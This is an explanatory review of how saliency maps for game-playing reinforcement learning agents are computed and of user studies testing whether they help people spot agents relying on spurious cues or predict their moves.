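# User studies of saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents

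## What is a saliency map of a game-playing agent, and how is it made?

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each part of a neural network's input affects the network's output. It is usually a coloured overlay on the input, bright where a change would alter the output a lot and clear where a change would do little. Researchers developed these maps for image classifiers, to see which pixels led to a label such as "dog". From about 2015 they also began to make them for agents, which here are programs that choose actions in a game. The map is laid over the game screen or board, and it is supposed to show what the agent's choice depended on, which a viewer can't see from a replay alone.

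Experiments are needed to show whether it does, and whether people can use what it adds. Those experiments are hard to understand without knowing how the colours are calculated, because "how strongly" and "output" can each mean several things.

### The agent

Breakout is an Atari 2600 game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play it, along with six other Atari games, from the screen alone. Their program turns each 210-by-160-pixel frame grey, shrinks it, crops it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The network takes this stack and outputs one number for each action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). The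 program nearly always takes the action with the highest number, repeats it for a few frames, and starts again. In Breakout it averaged 168 points, against 31 for an expert human and 1.2 for random play.

Such a network is trained by reinforcement learning. After each step it receives a reward, in this case the change in the score, and training adjusts the network to earn more reward over time, without anyone telling it which move is right. "Deep" means that the learner is a neural network with many layers.

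The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. The *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for turning its input into an action or into probabilities over actions. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The *value estimate* V(s) is its estimate of the return from state s before it has chosen an action. Mnih and colleagues plotted the value estimate during part of a game of Seaquest, in which the agent controls a submarine. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared at the edge of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone.

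Their network outputs Q-values, and the policy is to pick the action with the largest one. Actor-critic agents have two outputs, a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). For the policy, the network first produces one raw score per action, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so action i gets probability e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ.

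A saliency map can therefore be made for at least three outputs: a Q-value, the logits or the value estimate. Different methods use different ones.

### Gradient saliency

The oldest of the methods comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the easy case of a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values. There the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

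score(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂score/∂I at I₀.

The derivative w has one entry per pixel, and the size of each entry is that pixel's saliency. For a colour image, they took the largest of the three channels. Computing the whole map takes very little compute because it needs only one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) applied the technique to an Atari agent in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers who study agents often call the result Jacobian saliency, because a Jacobian is the table of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs.

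The maps tend to be hard to read. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows one for Ms. Pac-Man that highlights a vague region without indicating which object in it matters. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) attributes this difficulty to the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the output fastest, whether or not that direction has a physical meaning. Changing the image in that direction tends to make it less realistic.

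In Breakout, the input holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, but the game can vary only a few things: the positions of the ball and paddle, which bricks remain, and the score. A step along the gradient would slightly brighten some pixels and darken others all over the screen, adding a faint speckle without moving the ball or removing a brick. No such image appeared in the agent's training. Gradient saliency does not take that step, but it ranks pixels by how much they contribute to a change that the game could not produce.

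### The blur method

Greydanus and colleagues used a coarser method called perturbation saliency, which alters part of the input and measures how much the output changes. They removed the information around one spot by blurring it rather than pasting a grey square over it, because a square would add new edges and a new colour that the network might react to.

Start with the current frame, I, and a pixel at position (i, j). Make a blurred copy of the entire frame, A, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Then make a mask M, a bell-shaped bump centred on (i, j) with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel of the frame. If its peak stands at about 1, it has dropped to 0.61 five pixels out and to 0.14 at ten. Now mix the two frames, pixel by pixel:

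I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M.

The mixture is almost entirely the blurred copy near (i, j) and the original far away, with a transition too gradual to leave an edge. If the ball is at (i, j), its pixels spread into a smudge, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as making the policy less certain of where the ball is.

Next, run the network on both versions and compare the logits, z for the original and z′ for the mixture:

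S = ½‖z − z′‖².

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the saliency of position (i, j) for the policy is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. A separate map for the critic uses the value estimate in the same way, with S = ½(V − V′)². Greydanus and colleagues colour the policy map blue and the value map red, and lay both over each frame of the game to make a video.

Each position requires one more run of the network. Scoring every pixel of their agents' 80 by 80 frames would take 6,400 runs per frame, so they score only every fifth pixel in each direction. This takes 256 runs and produces a 16 by 16 grid of scores, which they enlarge to the size of the screen. The published maps look soft partly because of this coarse grid and partly because the mask is wide, so a viewer cannot tell whether a blue glow around the ball marks the ball or something three pixels away.

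The maps also leave out two kinds of information. Blurring a uniform area doesn't change it, so an empty stretch of black screen always scores zero, even if an object appearing there would completely change the agent's behaviour. The method also blurs only the current frame, so the map doesn't show what the agent remembers from earlier frames, which could include the ball's speed. Greydanus and colleagues tested the memory separately by shrinking it by 1% and recording the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball met the paddle. They called this preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

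### What the score does and does not track

S is only loosely connected to what the agent does, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a Breakout agent has three actions, left, right and stay, with logits 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The softmax gives left a probability of 73%. Blurring the ball changes the logits to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The changes are −1.0, +0.4 and 0, their squares sum to 1.16, and S = 0.58. Left is still the preferred action. The table adds three other changes that blurring other parts of the screen might cause.

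| Effect of the blur | New logits | S | Probability of left | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball blurred, as above | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.58 | 43% | left |
| All three logits rise by 1 | 3.0, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.50 | 73% | left |
| Only the logit for stay falls, by 2 | 2.0, 0.5, −1.9 | 2.00 | 80% | left |
| Left falls by 0.8, right rises by 0.8 | 1.2, 1.3, 0.1 | 0.64 | 41% | right |

In the second row, adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so no probability changes. The agent would play exactly as before, yet S is more than twice its value for the ball. The third row has the largest of the four scores, but its region mainly affects an action the agent was unlikely to take, while the only change that reverses the preferred action scores 0.64.

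How much the first row matters depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it always takes the most probable action, blurring the ball in this frame doesn't change what it does. If it samples its action from the probabilities, it now goes left less than half the time.

One could instead compute the score from the probabilities. The first row would then come to about 0.07 and the second to exactly zero, which seems closer to what a viewer wants to know. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps came out sharper. Simonyan and colleagues also preferred raw scores when they generated images to maximise a class, since the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. That is a sensible reason when the question concerns one class on its own, but an agent's choice among actions depends on how their scores compare.

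In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) objected that such maps mark features that affect actions other than the one a viewer wants explained. They proposed an alternative, SARFA, and tried it in a chess study.

### Object saliency

Iyer and colleagues thought that pixels were the wrong unit for people. Their method works on whole objects, such as a ghost, a pellet or a cherry in Ms. Pac-Man. It finds them by template matching, which slides a small picture of the object across the screen and looks for places where the two agree. It then paints over one object with the background colour, as though the object had never been there, and runs the network again. Write â for the action the agent chose, s for the original screen and s′ for the screen without the object. The object's saliency is

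S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â).

Unlike the blur score, S can be positive or negative. Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if removing it lowers the agent's expected reward (positive S) and "bad" if removing it raises the expected reward (negative S). Bad objects are typically ghosts. S is also easier to interpret than the blur score because it is in units of expected reward, rather than half a squared change in logits. It takes little computation, since a screen holds few objects.

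Painting out one object often produces an image close to a frame the game could draw, which is an advantage over adding a speckle or a smudge. This isn't guaranteed: removing a pellet from Ms. Pac-Man gives an ordinary frame, but removing the paddle from Breakout does not. The method also needs someone to supply the object templates, and the saliency map can't highlight an object that has no template.

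The difficulty in the second row of the table remains even when the score uses only one action. Suppose the Q-values for left and right are 10 and 9, and painting out a distant cherry lowers them to 7 and 6. The cherry gets a large score, S = 3, but it doesn't affect the choice between left and right, because their Q-values differ by 1 with or without it. Both values fall because the agent expects less reward in a maze without the cherry.

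Layer-wise relevance propagation is another family of methods, besides gradients and perturbations. It passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules. A later section covers it along with the user study that used it.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

The cherry illustrates an ambiguity that has no counterpart in image classification. A Q-value is the sum of two quantities, Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a). V(s) is how good the situation is, and A(s, a), called the advantage, is how much better or worse a particular action is than the policy's average. Only the advantage determines what the agent does. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that people who apply saliency maps to such agents often ignore this ambiguity. V(s) can easily be much larger than the advantage. For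 their own Pac-Man agent, they found states with Q-values around 1 and others with Q-values around 50.

Wang and colleagues built a network that computes value and advantage separately, and they drew a gradient map for each while it played Enduro, a racing game. On an open road, the value map highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank, because steering hardly matters when no car is in front. When a car appeared immediately ahead, the advantage map lit up too. An ordinary Q-network outputs only the sum of the two, so its map on the open road could well highlight the horizon, and a viewer who wanted to know why the car had drifted left would mistake the horizon for the reason.

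In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) draw a finer distinction between explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction with a road sign that gives the direction and distance to its destination. The car uses only the direction to choose its turn, so the direction explains its behaviour. It does not explain the outcome, because the left and right routes are equally long. The distance does not affect what the car does, but an observer would use it to predict how much driving remains. An explanation that marks only "the sign" could therefore be right about one of the three and wrong about another. Beechey and colleagues say that earlier work in their own line of research often left unclear which of the three was being explained.

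Agents also differ from classifiers because they act over time. A classifier maps one image to one label. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) stress in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that an agent picks a long series of actions whose effects interact, and that people use saliency maps to judge its behaviour over many frames. Each map still concerns one frame. To get from a highlight on the left of the brick wall to "the agent is digging a tunnel", a viewer has to supply the idea of a tunnel, the idea of a plan, and the link between them. Someone looking at a classifier's map for a picture of a dog can see where the dog is, but the reward that would confirm this interpretation of the agent may come hundreds of frames later, with no trace on the current screen.

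People usually read saliency maps informally. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure, in which a person looks at a few isolated frames from a fully trained agent and interprets its strategy. They warn that this invites storytelling after the fact. Atrey and colleagues note that nearly all the changes used to make these maps are applied to the image after the game has drawn it, whereas their own tests change the game's state and let the game redraw the screen.

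### Helpful and faithful

A saliency map is helpful if people who see it do better at some task, such as predicting the agent's next move or noticing that the agent relies on a cue it should not. It is faithful if it correctly shows what the agent's output depends on. A map can have either quality without the other, so an improvement in users' performance does not show that the map is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language-processing models, gives the example of an imagined system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Huber and colleagues raise the same concern about agents, where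 a user study on its own might measure only how convincing the maps look.

An accurate explanation can also fail to help people understand an AI. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people a task designed so that the correct explanation was known. Participants saw wiggly curves with a highlighted stretch and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. When the highlight fell exactly on the part that determined the class, they were right 69% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the 51 people in this group did very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 could say afterwards what pattern the AI used. When the highlight overlapped the right part by 70%, participants were right 54% of the time, so the explanation's accuracy did matter. The study used curves rather than games. A game screen gives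 viewers more to go on, but also more ways to be misled by what a human player would look at.

Faithfulness is also a property of the map, not of the agent. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of models trained with guidance on what their explanations should highlight, notes in passing that a higher fidelity score does not establish that a model relies on the intended evidence. If an agent plays Breakout by reading a stray mark in the corner of the screen, a faithful map lights up that corner. A map that lit up the ball would look more reasonable, but it would give anyone who trusted it a false belief about the agent.

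## Do saliency maps help people spot an agent that plays well for the wrong reason?

Greydanus and colleagues built agents much like the one that plays Breakout by using a stray mark on the screen. Such agents are *overfit*, meaning they score well by relying on a cue that would not help them if the game changed. Saliency maps could be especially useful here because people can't detect the problem from an agent's score and may not be able to detect it from its play. The researchers asked 31 students to compare an overfit agent with a sound one, first without maps and then with them. More students chose correctly with the maps, but the study was small and its design doesn't rule out other explanations. Later work, much of it on image classifiers, suggests that people do worse when they have no reason to suspect the cue.

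### The hint-pixel experiment

The experiment used Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, with a strong "expert" agent for each game. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame and lit only the one that stood for the expert's most probable action.

They then trained new agents to imitate the expert by predicting its actions. The overfit agents saw true hints, so they could copy the lit pixel and ignore the game. The control agents saw hint pixels with random values, so they had to use the ball, the paddle and the rest of the screen. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents averaged scores at or above human baselines. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

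Using maps made by the blur method, the researchers could spot the agents that played well for the wrong reason. The maps for these agents differed clearly from those for the control agents in all three games. The researchers took this as a check on the method, since it had picked out a region they already knew to be important. The check was stronger because the control agents had hint pixels too, and a method that simply highlighted any small bright dot would have highlighted theirs as well.

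Greydanus and colleagues inferred from the training that the overfit agents relied on the hints, so "already knew" is a little strong. They report no run in which they scrambled an overfit agent's hints to see whether its score collapsed. Copying the hints is so easy that the agents very probably did it. But the maps also highlighted the ball in some frames, and the published results don't show how much of the play depended on the hints and how much on the ball. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues called the example "contrived".

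### The survey

The 31 participants were students at Oregon State University. Each watched one overfit and one control agent play Breakout, answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of people:

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain videos | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
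| Control agent (correct) | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Overfit agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

In written comments, students generally said they switched to the control agent after seeing that the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

Participants also answered a question about which piece of visual information each agent primarily used. Without maps, 21 of the 31 named the ball for the overfit agent and 13 named it for the control agent. With maps, 21 named the hint pixels for the overfit agent. For the control agent, the number naming the ball fell from 13 to 10. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that this was probably because the maps showed the agent tracking the paddle and bricks as well. Nobody measured what the control agent relied on most, so the maps could have made participants' picture of it more accurate or more confused.

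Twenty-one students identified the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three identified the overfit agent's cue and still did not prefer the control agent. Perhaps they took the pixels for a normal part of the game. A saliency map can help a viewer find the cue, but the viewer still has to judge whether a good player should be using it.

### How much 31 answers can show

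Everyone saw the maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice. Some of the change could come from seeing the same clips again, or from students guessing that the researchers wanted a new answer. The comments about green dots and the answers about cues are evidence against this. Before seeing the maps, 21 students named the ball as the overfit agent's cue, so at most 10 could have named the hint pixels. A second viewing alone is unlikely to have raised that number to 21, although a list of answers that included the dots might have drawn some attention to them.

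The evidence on the main question is weaker. The gain of seven students is a net figure, and the paper doesn't report how many switched each way, so the result could be fairly solid or quite unremarkable. If the maps made no difference, a student who switched would be as likely to switch away from the control agent as towards it. Under that assumption, if seven switched towards it and none away, the probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would be 0.016. With eight towards and one away it would be 0.039, and with nine and two it would be 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published totals even allow 18 and 11, which gives 0.27.

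All 31 students judged the same pair of agents in the same game. A larger sample would have measured the effect for that pair more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether the maps help with other pairs. The task was also easier than the one a developer usually faces, because the students could compare the flawed agent with a sound one, and the question implied that the two differed.

Finally, the cue suited the blur method because the hint pixels were small and isolated, stayed in one place and lay outside the action of the game. Blurring would barely change a cue spread evenly over the screen, such as a slight change in brightness.

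### When viewers do not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger test with image classifiers. They planted a cue (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They then added the cue to images that a model had put in other classes, a check missing from the hint-pixel experiment. They counted the model as flawed only if it switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as clean only if it did so less than 10% of the time.

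Their user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend it for use) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the other. They compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. The first, SmoothGrad, is a saliency map that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The second, TCAV, scores how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as floppy ears, affects the output. The third ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

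| Explanation | Not told: clean model | Not told: flawed model | Told: clean model | Told: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know about the cue never conclusively rejected a flawed model, whichever explanation they had. People who had been warned about it did so only with TCAV. The median ratings are somewhat more favorable to saliency maps than the paper's title. Among people who had no warning, the median rating of the flawed model was 3 with a map and 4 without one, a difference reported as statistically significant, while the clean model's median was 4 either way. The maps seem to have made people less sure of the flawed model, but not enough to reject it.

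One difficulty is choosing the right images to look at. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to compute maps for the associated class on images that contain the cue, which is hard to do for a cue one hasn't thought of. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that such tools reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check", and describes a classifier that learned to recognise cars by a white square planted in the corner of the training images. The brightest point of the saliency map fell in that corner 96% of the time on images with the square, but only 56% of the time on images without it.

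False alarms are another problem. When Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to X-rays, the maps often highlighted it even for clean models that ignored it. The maps also did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps hold more information than people get out of them. They trained 100 flawed and 100 clean classifiers, then trained another network to tell from a single heatmap whether it came from a flawed or a clean one. On simple shapes, with new classifiers, the network was right 80% of the time when the planted cue was a square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise. But it had learned from many labelled maps of both kinds, which someone inspecting a single model does not have, and people often could not see the differences it used.

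Adebayo and colleagues limit their conclusions to image tasks, and agents differ in ways that could make a misleading cue either easier or harder to spot. Finding an image that contains the cue is less of a problem, because someone watching an agent sees hundreds of frames, and a cue such as a score display is present in nearly all of them. But a suspicious highlight is harder to recognize on a game screen, where an agent might have a good reason to use any of several moving objects, than in a photograph of a dog, where a highlight anywhere but on the dog looks wrong. The Breakout result still stands, since it involved a visible cue and a different kind of map, but the classifier study gives reason to doubt that the students would have done as well with a subtler cue.

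### Flaws that nobody planted

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Breakout survey, or a study in which people used saliency maps to check an agent that plays well for a flaw that researchers had not planted. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest recent test. Participants given saliency maps most often mistook a Ms. Pac-Man agent trained to lose lives for one trained to eat dots. The rest of the evidence comes from researchers interpreting maps of their own agents.

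In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) describe a Seaquest agent that earned a high reward by keeping its submarine at one depth and firing left or right when something appeared there. They used guided backpropagation, a form of gradient saliency that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The map strongly highlighted a fish at the submarine's depth and only faintly highlighted the others. They concluded that the agent had memorised its behaviour and could hardly cope if, for example, the fish began to swim diagonally.

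That may be right, but they did not test it by changing the fish's routes. A submarine that stays at one depth has little reason to react to fish elsewhere, so a sensible agent in the same position might produce much the same map. An ordinary replay also shows the submarine staying at one depth. Guided backpropagation was the most prone to false alarms of the four gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

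Rosynski and colleagues report a better example from debugging. While they were building another agent, maps of the part of the network that estimates value showed strong but chaotic gradients. This led them to two programming mistakes: a wrongly connected layer and a faulty merging of two parts of the network. The agent was already scoring more than 3,000 points, so its score had not revealed the mistakes. The code confirmed what the maps suggested, but the viewers were experts who knew the network's design.

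Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, report that saliency maps pointed to a real problem similar to the hint pixels, but one that nobody had planted. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving forward through the level. Maps made with the blur method highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, along with clouds and other background. The timer changes as the agent advances, so on a familiar level it can indicate the agent's position. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached the same training reward of 5,000. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Because these tests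 used newly trained agents, they show that the scoreboard was sufficient for training and hurt generalisation, but not how much the original agent relied on it.

In Pong, saliency maps did not help people spot this kind of agent. The game moves the enemy paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated, and an agent can position its own paddle by watching the enemy's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made the enemy paddle invisible while it went on playing, and the scores of ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. They discovered the reliance on the enemy paddle through a different kind of agent, which chooses its actions with a readable decision tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely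 ignored the ball.

The deep agents' saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible because a human player watches them too. The highlight on the enemy paddle would have looked the same if the agent had been following the ball and keeping track of its opponent. A highlight on a row of dots or a timer, by contrast, looks odd because nobody needs those to play well.

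## Do saliency maps help people predict an agent's next move?

Prediction is a good test of understanding because the agent's next move shows whether a person was right. For example, someone who believed that the Pong agents followed the ball would have wrongly expected them to keep returning it once the enemy paddle became invisible. Towers and colleagues describe prediction as the main way researchers have evaluated explanations of agents.

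Only two published experiments appear to have tested whether people predict a game-playing agent's next move better with saliency maps than with an alternative without maps. One involved 124 students and a purpose-built strategy game, and the other involved 40 people and Ms. Pac-Man. Neither showed that the maps improved predictions overall, and results in both varied widely between game situations.

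### A game with 14 decisions

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues divided 124 Oregon State University students into four groups of about 30. After each of the agent's moves, one group saw saliency maps, one saw a chart called reward bars, one saw both, and one saw no explanation. None of the students was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 78% had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games, in which players command armies without taking turns. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyzes the same experiment at greater length.

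Anderson and colleagues wrote their own game because a commercial one such as StarCraft II offers a huge number of possible actions, and viewers can miss the decisions researchers want to ask about. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into four quarters. At each decision point, it has to attack an object in one of the quarters. These objects include forts, cities and other tanks, and each may be a friend or an enemy. The agent gains points by damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the round ends when it dies. A big enemy fort may be worth more points than a small one but does more damage to the tank, so the agent has to weigh immediate points against its future health.

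Every student worked through the same 14 decision points over four rounds. At each one, the student saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. The student then saw the attack and the explanation. An explanation could therefore improve predictions only by teaching students something that applied to later maps. At the end, the students described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers used the descriptions and the predictions as two measures of each student's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the agent worked.

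### Reward bars and attribute maps

Reward bars split a Q-value into kinds of reward. This agent had six: damage to enemy forts, to friendly forts, and to towns or cities, and the destruction of each. A separate small neural network estimated the future reward of each kind, and the agent added the estimates together:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a).

It then attacked the object with the largest total. The chart showed 24 bars, six for each of four possible attacks. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how to read such a chart.

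| Kind of reward | Attack the big fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | +60 | +30 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | +70 | +90 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −25 | −40 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −15 | −25 |
| Town or city damaged | −5 | −10 |
| Town or city destroyed | −5 | −5 |
| Total (Q-value) | 80 | 40 |

The agent would attack the big fort, even though it predicts more reward for destroying forts if it attacks the small one. The bars show the gains and losses it predicts from each attack, and they are exact because the agent uses the same numbers to choose.

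The saliency maps came from a form of perturbation saliency that changes one attribute of one object at a time. The program removed a tank, switched an object from enemy to friend, made a big object small, turned a fort into a city, or raised and lowered an object's health by 30%. It ran the network again after each change and recorded

|Q_c(s′, a) − Q_c(s, a)|,

where s′ is the altered state and c is the kind of reward. Five small maps, one for each attribute, showed the results in colours from black to white. Unlike a blur, a change of this kind gives a situation that the game could plausibly contain.

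The maps still leave out much of what a student would need to predict the agent's move. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a bright fort on the health map shows that its health matters but not whether the agent prefers strong or weak targets. The students who had only saliency maps saw one row of five, for the attack the agent had chosen. A bright object may also have no effect on the choice, as with the distant cherry in Ms. Pac-Man.

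Brightness is also hard to compare between attributes. The program divided each map by the largest value its attribute had reached for that kind of reward in 16,855 games, so a white spot on the size map could stand for a very different number of points than a white spot on the health map.

### Better descriptions of the agent

Anderson and colleagues scored each description against four ideas, worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Descriptions gained a few extra points for subtler observations and lost up to 15 for misconceptions.

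Students who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (F(1, 59) = 8.369, p = 0.005). The published figures imply a substantial gap of about 23 points between the two averages, although the standard deviation within the groups was about 31 points. Reward bars made a significant difference when everyone who saw them, with or without saliency maps, was compared with everyone who did not (p = 0.0123). The same comparison for saliency maps fell short of significance (p = 0.0858).

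The results don't clearly show that the reward bars helped more than the maps. The two p-values correspond to gains of roughly 0.46 standard deviations for the bars and 0.31 for the maps, and with 124 people a difference that small could well be chance. The two gains also add up to about the gap between the students with both explanations and those with neither (0.74), so there is little sign that combining the explanations brought any extra benefit. The true p-values may be slightly larger than the published ones, because the researchers assigned explanations at random to sessions of one to six people but analysed the students as independent individuals.

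The reward bars did reveal that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. Students would have struggled to work this out from the play, but the bars showed the penalties directly. Eight students noticed it, all of whom had seen reward bars. Anderson and colleagues called the agent "paranoid". During training it had sometimes picked its target at random to explore, and some of those attacks hit friends. Its learning method, SARSA, counted these accidents in its estimates of future reward, and the estimates stayed the same after training, when the random attacks stopped.

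Saliency maps may have helped students notice that the agent behaved differently when close to death, tending to go on what looked like suicide missions. Of the 15 students who mentioned this, 10 had seen saliency maps. About half of all the students had seen them, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. For the eight students who noticed the paranoia, that probability is under 1%.

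The scoring may have favoured reward bars. Students earned 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 who said so had seen the bars, which show the expected score for every possible attack. These 36 students may have understood the agent better, or they may have repeated what was on the chart. Two of the six researchers who drew up the scoring had also designed the agent, and the four main ideas in the scoring were the ones the designers wanted the agent to follow.

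### No clear gain in predictions

The predictions showed no comparable benefit. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and the group that predicted best kept changing.

| Decision points | Situation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy choices, such as a map with only one enemy | At least 75% of the students without explanations were right |
| 4, 7 | An enemy tank threatens a friend, but the agent attacks something else | All groups at or below 25%; those with reward bars did best |
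| 10, 12 | The agent attacks neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | All groups at or below 25%; students with both explanations did best |
| 6, 9, 11 | Mixed | Students without explanations did best and those with both did worst |

With four quarters to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. At point 10, all 32 students who had only reward bars were wrong, which would almost never happen by chance. Many of them probably applied the same mistaken rule. One wrote that the agent would attack the big fort with the lowest health.

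The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to fight, but at point 4 many students expected it to deal with the tank, as a human player might. The reward bars seemed to help, perhaps because they showed that none of the six kinds of reward was for damaging a tank. About two-thirds of the 19 students who predicted correctly had seen the bars. Saliency maps alone didn't seem to help, although people most needed an explanation in situations like this.

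The students who had only saliency maps made the best predictions at five of the 14 decision points. One of the two groups with reward bars did best at five. These counts are weak evidence that either explanation helps, because with about 30 students in each group, a gap of 20 percentage points at a single decision point could be chance.

Anderson and colleagues did not report an overall comparison of accuracy, arguing that pooling such different situations would cancel out opposite effects. The concern is reasonable, since an explanation that helps with tanks and hurts elsewhere could look useless on average. But analyzing each decision separately makes it easy to find patterns that are due to chance. If the groups' ranks were random at every point, there would be about a one in ten chance that, at three or more of the 14 points, the students without explanations came first and those with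 both came last. An overall figure would at least have shown whether the explanations did more good than harm across these maps.

### Did the students have too much to read?

Anderson and colleagues attribute the poor predictions at points 6, 9 and 11 to information overload. Other measurements support this. Students had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each later one. Those with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At every decision, showing both explanations also added more time than the sum of what the maps and the bars each added alone. One student who saw both complained that it was "confusing all around".

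However, the time-outs affected only about 4% of that group's decisions, so they can't explain much of the error by themselves. The students with both explanations also saw four rows of saliency maps, compared with one row for those with maps alone. They may have struggled because of the number of maps rather than the need to combine two kinds of explanation, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

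Students who had seen the reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than those who had seen only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation. The maps may have been easier to understand, or students may not have tried very hard to use them.

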